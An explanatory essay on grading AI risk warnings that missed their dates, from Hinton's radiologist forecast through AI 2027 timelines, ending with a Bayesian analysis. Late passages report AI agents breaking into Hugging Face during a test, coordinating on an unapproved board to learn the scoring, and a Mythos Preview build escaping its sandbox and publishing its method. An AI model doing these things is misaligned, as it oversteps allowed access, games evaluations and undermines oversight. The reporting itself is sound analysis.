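# How to judge AI risk warnings that were right about direction but wrong about timing

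## What does it mean to be right about direction and wrong about timing?

People warn about possible harms from artificial intelligence (AI) so that others will act, and their warnings often come with a date. Sometimes the date passes without the event, even though the technology has kept developing as predicted. The person who gave the warning may then say that the direction was right and only the timing was wrong. Direction means the kind of change that is coming, regardless of when. A timing error is the gap between the predicted date and the date of the event or, if the event hasn't happened yet, the fact that the predicted date has passed.

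A well-known case concerns radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. On 27 October 2016, at a Creative Destruction Lab conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the method behind most modern image recognition, would do better than radiologists. He added that it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers that Hinton was extraordinarily confident and that none of the other researchers on stage pushed back. The five-year period ended in October 2021 and the ten-year period in October 2026.

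*Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports Hinton's reply, which he emailed to the New York Times. He wrote that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong on timing but not on direction.

### What happened to radiologists

American radiology does not appear to be in decline. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, a report on a Yale study, says the number of practising radiologists rose 12 percent, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022. Increases in other counts range from about 10 percent over the last decade to the American College of Radiology's 17.3 percent for 2014 to 2023. The 26 percent cited in many articles is a projection for 2055, as HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* makes clear. Most of the growth only kept up with the population, as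 there were 11.1 radiologists per 100,000 people in 2010 and 11.5 in 2022.

Radiologists' pay has risen much faster than their numbers. They earned $571,000 on average in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, though the survey behind that figure reached only about 177 of them (Stempniak, *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*). In May 2026 there were 7,469 open radiology posts (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). High pay and unfilled posts could come from a shortage of radiologists rather than a growth in work, and the flat number of radiologists per head suggests that a shortage is part of the cause. But the work also grew, with caseloads rising by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025.

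AI also got better at reading images, and on some tests it outperformed radiologists almost immediately. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the 2017 model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* reports that by early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned some 80,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or first by AI, which sent only the suspicious scans to two doctors. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy* reports early results in which doctors detected 20 percent more cancers in the AI group and the radiologists' workload fell by 44 percent.

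Some systems now go further. According to Blake's *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (2026), the company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast screens without direct review by a radiologist. Hinton's ten years ran out a month later. American regulators have been slower. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a tool that writes preliminary reports on chest X-rays, but the designation speeds the FDA's review and is not an approval.

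Good test scores have also predicted performance in hospitals poorly. Mousa found that a model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital where it was not trained, and that most models look for only one finding in one type of image. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurers, pay only when a licensed physician does the final read. About half of American radiologists use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. The article is a response to Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, who thinks AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" today. So people in medicine still disagree about how much of the 2016 prediction has come true.

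### Which direction?

Whether Hinton had the direction right depends on which claim one takes him to have made. There are at least three candidates:

- AI will read images better than radiologists do. This has been true on many narrow tests since 2017. Nobody has shown it for the whole range of scans that pass through a hospital.
- AI will read most images, and radiologists will check the results. Hinton said in July 2025 that this was what he had meant, in an interview that Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) transcribes. The change is under way and far from finished.
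- Hospitals will need fewer radiologists. So far the opposite has happened.

"Wrong on timing" fairly describes the second claim. Hinton told the interviewer that he had been off "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. Tripling his five-year forecast from 2016 gives 2031, although he declined to be held to an exact factor.

This reading of Hinton's words predates 2025, as he qualified the claim within months of making it. In a forum thread that IDWick (2017) opened under the title *Interesting New Yorker article about Deep-Learning, Medicine and Radiology*, one radiologist quotes him as saying that the role would evolve from perceptual work that a trained pigeon could probably do to far more cognitive work.

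Hinton's advice to "stop training radiologists" does not follow from the claim that radiologists will check what a machine has read. It depends on the claim that fewer radiologists will be needed, and the error in that claim was not one of timing. Hinton has since more or less conceded this. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called it a "bad prediction" and gave two reasons. Demand for scans is elastic, meaning that doctors order more scans when they get cheaper to read. He had also based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted images.

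Neither mistake goes away if one waits longer, and the first was avoidable in 2016. When hospitals replaced film with digital systems in the early 2000s, Mousa writes, one Vancouver hospital raised its radiologists' productivity by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT. No radiologists lost their jobs, and between 2000 and 2008 the use of imaging per insured American patient rose by 60 percent. Researchers had also measured how radiologists spend their day. A 2012 study of three hospitals put direct image interpretation at 36 percent of their time. (The share is probably higher for the many who now work remotely, as one of Mousa's readers objected.)

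This doesn't show that the number of radiologists will keep rising. Elastic demand protects the job only while a human has to take part in each reading. Wachter, who chairs a department of medicine, suspects that over several decades medicine will come to need fewer radiologists, or the same number for far more scans. When the interviewer asked Hinton in June 2026 whether there would be more radiologists or fewer, he said he didn't know for sure.

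### The parts of a warning

Gans splits Hinton's statement into a prediction, which was within Hinton's expertise, and a prescription, which depended on many things outside it. The statement is easier to grade if it is split further into the event, the direction, the date, the probability and the action urged. In the 2025 interview, Hinton also gave a rough estimate of the risk that AI destroys humanity, and the two warnings differ in almost all of these parts.

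| Part | Radiologists (2016) | Catastrophe (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Deep learning does better than radiologists | AI wipes out humanity |
| Direction | Machines take over the reading of scans | AI systems grow more capable and seek more power |
| Date | Five years, perhaps ten | Within 20 years |
| Probability | No number; "completely obvious" | About 20 percent, a "gut feeling" |
| Action urged | Stop training radiologists now | International research on making AI benevolent |

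The parts of a warning depend on one another. An American radiologist needs ten or eleven years of training after college: four of medical school, a preliminary year, four of residency and one or two of fellowship. If machines were going to outdo radiologists by 2021, a student who started medical school in 2016 would have qualified five years too late, and "stop now" was sensible advice. If the date were 2031, the same student would get several years of practice first. If it were "several decades" away, the advice would have no force for anyone choosing a career in 2016. A timing error that seems minor to someone interested in where technology is going can therefore be all that matters to someone deciding what to do.

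### What a passing date can refute

A prediction's wording matters as much as its parts. A claim that something *will happen by year X* is false if the year ends without the event, even if the event happens later. Hinton's statement had this form, with a hedge. In an online thread titled *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, a commenter turned the hedge into a test by saying that deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, apart from any legal requirement for a trained physician. Because the test had a date, the prediction could fail it, and it did. November 2026 has passed, and even Katz speaks only of a great many radiologists, not all.

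A claim that something will happen some day may become less believable as time passes, but no date can refute it. Hinton made such a claim in June 2026, when he said that "in the end" AI will read nearly all scans. It may well be true, but it is different from the claim he made in 2016 and much easier to defend. Moving from a dated claim to an undated one is the off-on-timing defence: the event will still happen, and only the date was wrong. A radiology resident writing in The New Republic in 2024 complained that such predictions "can always be updated". The year before, Hinton had given deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, which moved the date to between 2033 and 2038.

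Other warnings give a chance that an event will happen at a particular stage rather than in a particular year, for instance when a company releases its next, more powerful system. If nothing happens at that stage, this is only weak evidence against the warning, which allowed for that outcome. Several uneventful stages in a row can be stronger evidence, depending on the size of the chance. Suppose someone gives a 5 percent chance for each of ten releases, independently. The probability that all ten pass without incident is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so that person should expect a clean record. At 30 percent per release, the probability falls to about 3 percent, and a clean record would come close to refuting the warning. If someone says only that the event "might" happen, nobody can tell how much a clean record counts against the warning.

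Some warnings are conditional claims that something *will happen if nothing is done*. If the date passes without the event, the warning is refuted only if nothing was done, because otherwise the claim was never tested. This makes conditional warnings easy to abuse, since someone can nearly always credit some action with preventing the event. Readers can guard against this by checking whether the action took place and was large enough to matter. For example, nobody can argue that American medicine avoided a glut of radiologists by heeding Hinton and cutting back on training, because the number of radiology residents rose by 23 percent between 2010 and 2024.

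### False alarms, misses and time to prepare

The horizon is the last date that a forecast, or the scoring of it, covers. A false alarm is a warning whose event does not happen by that date, and a miss is an event that no warning preceded. Gans explains the two errors with the canary that miners took underground to detect gas. If the bird dies of something else, the miners have a false alarm. If gas builds up and the bird stays well, they have a miss, which is very rare with a good canary. He takes the health of radiology as reassurance about other jobs, because radiology seemed so exposed to AI. That is reasonable, but radiology's health is evidence only about AI's effects so far, and later effects could differ.

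Anyone who warns more readily will produce more false alarms and fewer misses. False alarms are also more common when the event is rare. *Smithsonian* points out that any test for an uncommon disease will produce many false positives because most people who take it are healthy. The same is true of warnings about uncommon disasters, so a false alarm is weak evidence that the person who raised it was careless.

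Whether a warning counts as a false alarm depends on its time horizon. That horizon has to come from what the person said at the time, because a grader who accepts each new date will never record a false alarm. Hinton's claim that AI would be reading most scans was a false alarm in October 2021 under his original five-year horizon, but it is still open under his later revision, which tripled that horizon.

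Lead time, the time between a warning and the event, limits what anyone can do to prepare. The five years in Hinton's 2016 warning were less than half the time it takes to train one radiologist. If AI is reading most scans by 2031, the lead time will have been fifteen years, long enough for a hospital to adapt without turning any students away. The Mayo Clinic did roughly that. Its radiology leaders formed a group in 2016, partly because of Hinton's warning, to work out what AI would mean for them. By 2025, Lohr reports, the department had an AI team of 40 and more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016.

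### Accuracy, trust and the decision to warn

"Was Hinton right?" combines three questions that can have different answers. One is whether his claim was accurate, which we can judge by comparing each part of it with what happened. If he had given a probability, we could do this exactly with a scoring rule, which turns a stated probability and an outcome into a grade. His dated claim had not come true after five years, if it meant anything broader than narrow test performance. His claim that machines would get much better at reading images holds up well.

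Whether to trust Hinton's next prediction depends less on the size of his error than on the reason for it and his record on other predictions. By his own account, he understood image recognition but not hospitals. That is a reason to give more weight to his views on what AI will be able to do than to his views on who will lose their jobs, but it is hard to conclude much more from a single case.

The last question is whether Hinton was right to give the warning, which depends on what he could have known in 2016 and on the likely consequences of acting or not acting on it. The resident in *The New Republic* knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Wachter writes that in 2020 graduates of US medical schools filled only 41 percent of radiology residency places, as students decided the field was too risky. He does not separate Hinton's influence from whatever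 else students were hearing. A medical graduate who decided against radiology in 2017 would otherwise have finished training in 2023 or 2024, during a shortage of radiologists.

If the training programmes themselves had followed the warning, the damage would have been far greater. They offered between roughly 1,100 and 1,450 places a year over this period, so a ten-year halt would have cancelled more than 10,000 places in a profession of about 38,000 people. Yet the same warning helped prompt the Mayo Clinic's investment in AI, which its radiologists seem to welcome.

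## What happened to earlier dated warnings about AI?

Hinton's 2016 warning is unusually easy to grade because he named an event and a date. Many of the best-known warnings about AI lack one or the other, and people who retell them tend to supply the missing detail themselves, so it helps to check the original wording before judging. A warning was on time if the event happened within the stated period, and early if the period ended before the event happened. It was wrong about direction if things moved the other way. If the period hasn't ended, the warning can't be graded yet, however good or bad it looks now.

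### The model "too dangerous to release"

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that learned to write by predicting the next word in a large body of text. OpenAI published a small version and held back the full one. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says that OpenAI had declared the model "too dangerous to release".

Those words do not appear in OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company wrote that it was worried about malicious uses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. It called its decision an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It gave no date or probability for any of these uses.

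OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November 2019. It reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It did have evidence that misuse was possible, because researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies, although that is only weak evidence of what extremists themselves would do. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next size down, so holding back the full model no longer seemed to achieve much.

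The warning was a false alarm if judged over those nine months, but OpenAI never set that deadline or any other. In August 2019 it had written that the issues with large models "are going to grow, rather than diminish, over time", and in November it expected more misuse once the text became more coherent. These predictions have held up. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux operating system, described months of receiving what he and his colleagues called "AI slop", machine-written security reports that were obviously wrong. Bogus bug reports are a modest harm, but they are close to the automated fakery on OpenAI's list.

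The warning issued with GPT-2 got the direction right but gave no date, so it deserves only modest credit. People remember it as a claim that GPT-2 itself was too dangerous, which turned out to be wrong.

### Biological weapons and hacking

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 25 July 2023 he gave a US Senate subcommittee a much more definite warning. Amodei (2023) explained in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* that some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could fill in those steps, and found that the systems of 2023 could fill in some of them, unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all of them,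 "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

Amodei warned of a capability, not an attack, and he attached a condition. The window for his warning ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

Both points got lost quickly. In IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, Amodei "predicted" that malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons within two or three years. That sentence omits the condition, and a reader could easily take it for a forecast of an attempt. Amodei may have left the condition out himself when he spoke, since a passage from the hearing in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* also lacks it and differs from the written text in other ways.

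By early 2026 both leading American companies had acted as if the capability had arrived or was close. OpenAI had raised its biological risk rating to "High" and Anthropic had moved to its "ASL-3" level, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Each company's rules call for stricter safeguards at these levels. A company can move up a level as a precaution, so these changes don't prove that any model could supply every missing step, but they do put the capability at about the time Amodei expected it.

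It is harder to judge whether the danger would have followed without guardrails, because the companies added them. But their guardrails cannot have covered every case. Amodei had told the senators that other developers might behave less responsibly, and that bad actors could steal a model or adapt one that anybody can download. No large biological attack using AI is publicly known, which leaves this part of the warning untested.

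In the same testimony, Amodei raised a less noticed concern, that people could misuse AI "on a grand scale" in cybersecurity within two to three years. In April 2026, 33 months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. On a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview turned a flaw into a working attack 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

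People outside the company saw a change too. Kroah-Hartman said that "something happened a month ago, and the world switched", and that AI-written reports had gone from slop to good. The warning was therefore on time about what AI would be able to do. Amodei had also warned of misuse, but Anthropic's first use of Mythos was defensive.

### Did Mythos turn out to be a false alarm?

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It planned to develop safeguards on a less risky model, then make models of this class widely available. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company released one to everybody in June 2026.

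In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated the release as proof that the panic had been unfounded. He wrote that the world had not ended, Anthropic's valuation had jumped, and two months later the company had "tacked some guardrails on" and started selling Mythos. He has a point about incentives, because a company that calls its own product frighteningly powerful is also advertising it. The developer Simon Willison made the same observation about the Mythos announcement, though he thought the caution was probably warranted.

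However, Marcus's argument doesn't work well as a judgment of Anthropic's warning. The warning was about releasing the model before it had safeguards, and the company had said from the start that a wider release would follow. A quiet summer after a release with safeguards can't show what would have happened in April without them. The warning would look weaker if the safeguards had turned out to be trivial, or if equally capable models had been freely available in April and had caused no harm. The GPT-2 episode comes closer to meeting that second condition. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, pointed out in 2019 that others could easily replicate the work, so holding it back protected very little.

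### Entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He gave no probability.

Many people remember this as a prediction of a "white-collar bloodbath". Axios used the word "bloodbath" in its headline and text, but never in a quotation from Amodei. He did say that most workers were "unaware that this is about to happen", which is much firmer than "could". People can therefore cite that sentence to hold him to a confident forecast, or cite the one with "could" to excuse him.

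So far the large effect has not arrived. American unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*. Peter McCrory, the economist in that headline, works for Amodei. He compared workers whose tasks people often hand to Claude with workers whose tasks they don't, and found no relative rise in unemployment in the exposed group. His explanation is that AI is very uneven, and he could find no job in the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations in which Claude handles every task. But he found that hiring of young workers in exposed occupations had softened over the past year.

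McCrory also forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment by mid-2027. If he is right, another year of Amodei's window will pass without the predicted rise, and all of it would have to happen in the remaining three years.

Lichtenberg's judgement that the data undermine the "magnitude and timeline" of the warning is a little early, because only about an eighth of the window had passed by December 2026. The early end of the range looks wrong, since one year was clearly not enough. The late end requires unemployment to more than double by 2030, which is still possible but has not become noticeably more likely. Weaker hiring of young people fits the direction of the warning, but it would also fit a much milder warning.

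Amodei's position has shifted since his first warning. In May 2026 he suggested that when AI does 90 percent of a job, people expand the remaining 10 percent and become far more productive, which is close to what happened in radiology when imaging got cheaper. A month later he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". As with Hinton, the version to grade is the original, from May 2025.

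### AI 2027 and its moving dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed of the dated warnings, is a story about how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards, with figures for revenue, computing power and test scores. In the story, AI takes over all programming at the leading company during 2027, then its research, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent, far beyond human ability. In one ending the companies race on, and in the other, more hopeful one they slow down.

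Many readers took the title as a prediction that all this would happen in 2027. The authors say that 2027 was their *mode*, the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI as good as top experts at nearly all mental work. Their *medians*, the dates by which they saw a 50 percent chance of AGI, were later, because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier. So a person can consistently call 2027 the most likely year and still think that AGI will probably come after it.

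AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* contains the medians of two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, over several years:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
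| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When the forecast dates moved later over the winter, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and several other papers ran similar stories. Some compared the old mode with the new median, which made Kokotajlo's revision look like nearly four years when it was two or three. The authors concede that they had not displayed their old medians prominently. Lifland also said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline had matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Readers who took 2027 to be the forecast as of April 2025 were therefore mistaken, though they would have been right a year earlier.

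In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions that had already come due. Across the quantities they measured, they found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace overall. For example, the best score on a standard programming test was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, against a predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The group also judged that the scenario was on track in predicting that AI would be good at hacking and of real help to someone designing a biological weapon by late 2025.

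A pace translates directly into a new date. From April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 33 months. At 65 percent of the speed, the same developments take about 51 months, and superintelligence moves to mid-2029. (The group put it about a year later still, because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.)

This method is useful, but it leaves the grader a lot of freedom. The group got 58 to 66 percent when they averaged over categories of prediction, and a median of 84 percent when they counted each prediction separately. They preferred the lower figures because nearly half of the separate predictions were about computing power. Progress on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was at 104 percent of the pace of one trajectory from their 2025 model, but at 66 percent of the pace of the trajectory they had published, which contained an error. The group published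 all these numbers, which is more than most forecasters do, but a less scrupulous grader could have reported only the ones that suited them.

The dates then moved earlier again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly and raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 percent (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By the same arithmetic as before, that puts the end of the story between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

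The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that on this measure reality was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. His model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November at less than 4 percent.

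They published in a hurry and say that the modelling may contain errors. METR's estimate is also imprecise, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. Even so, a grader in January 2026 would have called *AI 2027* too early, and a grader in November would have called it on time or even late. Neither could have known whether the forecast was right, because 2027 hadn't begun. Both would have relied on the latest evidence about speed, which changed direction twice in eighteen months.

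Anthropic's similar prediction, that AGI will arrive by early 2027, is still unresolved. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes that some of the company's statements ("we expect") sound like a probability above 50 percent, while others sound weaker. Redwood expected the prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027. It also expected AI to have roughly doubled the speed of research engineering inside the leading companies by early 2027. If METR is right that AI has nearly doubled the overall rate of progress at Anthropic, which is a bigger change than faster engineering, then Redwood's engineering forecast was too cautious.

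### Does a smaller event count?

Warnings about losing control of AI rarely have dates, and if the worst outcomes they describe happened, nobody would be left to judge the warnings. Smaller events might partly bear them out, and the leading candidate happened in July 2026. During an OpenAI test of hacking skill, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents had coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

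Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony covers an event like this fairly well. He said that as AI systems gained autonomy "we may face increasing challenges in controlling them", and he described a spectrum of problems with a threat to humanity at its extreme end. The break-in falls on that spectrum, well short of the extreme. In a similar earlier incident, a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic was still developing escaped a sealed test environment and posted details of its method on public websites. Amodei gave no date, so his timing can't be judged, but he has been right about the direction.

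A warning that AI will take over or wipe people out combines several claims: that AI agents will act against their instructions, that they will do so on a large scale, that they will seek lasting power, and that people will be unable to stop them. The break-in supports the first claim and, to some extent, the second. The agents were trying to see how their test was scored, which is poor evidence for the third, and the loss of control was temporary. It is better to say which claims the break-in supports and leave the others open than to give the whole warning "half credit".

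People who gave a warning should also get credit for a smaller event only if they described it, or the mechanism behind it, beforehand, because with enough AI systems in use something will always go wrong somewhere. *AI 2027* shows why this matters. It predicted that by late 2025 AI models in public use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. The group behind the forecast later noted a possible counterexample, in which a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". That incident was frightening, but it would count against the forecast, even though the group is very worried about AI.

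### Have they cried wolf?

People who warn about AI are often accused of having cried wolf, and the usual reply is that nobody can point to the false alarms. A forum essay written from the AI safety side made this reply at the start of 2025. Its author had asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. Most responses cited proposals for regulation, some of which would have applied to models that now look harmless. The author counted these as mistakes but not as failed predictions. The search wasn't thorough, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the author's followers were mostly sympathetic.

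The cases above give the essay limited support, since none of them is a specific forecast of catastrophe by a credible person that has since proved false. People who claim that such forecasts have failed also tend not to give examples. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. He lists famine, overpopulation and peak oil, but cites no dated prediction about AI.

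This defence is weaker than it sounds, because hardly any warnings of AI catastrophe name an event and a date that has already passed, so few could have been proved wrong yet. It also covers only catastrophe. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was specific and came from about as credible a source as there is, and it failed. The essay also appeared before the jobs warning and *AI 2027*, which critics can eventually check.

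The essay's author wrote that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged within ten years, it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf. This is the one real test the author offered, and it sets a deadline of about 2035 that critics can record.

### Who chose the sample?

These conclusions depend on which warnings one looks at. The ones in this section are famous, and whether a warning becomes famous depends a lot on how it turned out. People retell the GPT-2 story because it sounds silly in hindsight. Almost nobody quotes Amodei's remark about hacking, which came true, perhaps because people now take it for granted that AI can find security flaws.

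The eight warnings in the table below are also not independent trials, because their sources overlap. Amodei gave or co-wrote five, his company issued a sixth, and the other two come from *AI 2027*. A good or bad score for them would be evidence about two small groups of people at most.

Another problem with a list of warnings is that it can include false alarms but not events that nobody warned about. Finding those requires starting from what happened and checking who predicted it. Benjamin Todd (2026) did something like this for the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd writes that it seems to have done so in September 2026, although formal validation of the result could take several years. He found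 that nearly everyone, including himself, had underestimated progress on most measures of AI's abilities. The main exception was company leaders, whose predictions were only a little too early. What they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. He rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

Like a list of famous failures, Todd's sample is hand-picked, but it gives almost the opposite impression. It consists largely of forecasts about test scores and revenue. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected little change in employment and economic growth by now. The cases in this section divide in a similar way. Warnings about AI's capabilities have mostly been on time, while the one about its effect on employment is running behind its earliest date. Hinton's mistake was also about employment. These are few cases, but they suggest checking whether a warning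 is about capabilities or employment before considering who made it.

The best protection against selective examples is to fix the sample before the outcomes are known. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades all of them in the following edition. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. Few of these predictions were warnings, so the 48 percent success rate doesn't measure how often warnings come true. Nobody seems to have kept a comparable register of warnings. Until someone does, a claim that AI warnings are usually right or usually wrong will mostly depend on who picked the examples.

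The table grades each warning by its original wording.

| Warning | Stated period | Stated probability | Situation in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models could mass-produce fake and abusive text (OpenAI, 2019) | None | None | Little misuse of GPT-2 found in 2019; more with later models | No date to grade; right direction |
| Without guardrails, AI could supply every missing step for a biological weapon (Amodei, 2023) | July 2025 to July 2026 | "Substantial risk" | Companies raised their risk levels and added safeguards | Capability roughly on time; danger untested |
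| People could misuse AI for hacking on a grand scale (Amodei, 2023) | July 2025 to July 2026 | None | Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws | Capability on time |
| AI will become harder to control as it gains autonomy (Amodei, 2023) | None | None | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No date to grade; right direction |
| AI will be good at hacking and help with biological weapons (*AI 2027*, 2025) | Late 2025 | None | On track, by the authors' own grading | On time |
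| AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence (*AI 2027*, 2025) | 2027 as most likely year | Under 50 percent by end of 2027 | Pace of 70 to 90 percent in August, then a sharp acceleration | Window open |
| AI could halve entry-level office jobs; unemployment of 10 to 20 percent (Amodei, 2025) | May 2026 to May 2030 | None | Unemployment 4.2 percent in June; softer hiring of the young | Window open; earliest date missed |
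| AGI will arrive (Anthropic) | By early 2027 | Unclear | Not yet | Window open |

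## How much should a missed date lower belief in the danger?

A predicted harm may not happen by its date because the danger was never real, or because it is real but hasn't caused harm yet. The missed date is often more likely under one explanation than the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the missed date should change the probability that the danger is real.

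Suppose there are 100 possible worlds that all look the same today, and the danger is real in 50 of them. If a real danger would strike by the stated date in 90 percent of cases, it would strike in 45 of those 50 worlds. When the date passes without the event, we can cross out those 45, which leaves 5 dangerous worlds and 50 safe ones. The probability that the danger is real has fallen from 50 percent to 5/55, or about 9 percent. If a real danger would strike by the date in only 20 percent of cases, we can cross out just 10 worlds, and the probability falls to 40/90, or about 44 percent.

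For the general case, let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, and let *F* be the probability that a real danger would have struck by now. The chance that the danger is real but hasn't struck is *p*(1 − *F*). The chance of a quiet date for any reason is 1 − *pF*, because a date is only eventful if the danger is real and strikes. After a quiet date, the probability that the danger is real is therefore

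*p*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *pF*).

When several dates pass, one can apply the formula again each time, with *F* as the chance that a real danger which has held off so far would strike before the next date. Starting from 50 percent, the results are:

| *F* for each date | Belief after one missed date | Belief after three missed dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| 20% | 44% | 34% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% |

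The drop in belief depends much more on how much probability the warning placed before the missed date than on how many dates were missed. One miss at 90 percent lowers belief slightly more than ten misses at 20 percent each.

How much belief should remain after a miss also depends on how much there was before it. After one miss at 90 percent, someone who was 99 percent sure of the danger should still be 91 percent sure, while someone who began at 10 percent should drop to about 1 percent. Both have cut their odds by a factor of ten, so they give the miss the same weight and differ only because they started with different beliefs.

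### The doctor and the rising dose

*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, defends warnings with a low *F*. Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then advises against any higher dose, but the patient takes 250 mg and later 500 mg, again without harm. The patient, now sure that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

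The doctor said only that any particular dose might kill. Alexander saw people making the patient's mistake about the war in Ukraine. Some commentators concluded that the fear of escalation was wrong because Russia had not started a world war when Ukraine's allies supplied HIMARS rockets, ATACMS missiles or F-16 jets. He compares the theory that each new weapon carries a 2 percent chance of a Russian nuclear strike with the theory that it carries none. If the two start out equally likely, three deliveries without a strike lower the probability of the first only from 50 to 48.5 percent, as the top row of the table shows.

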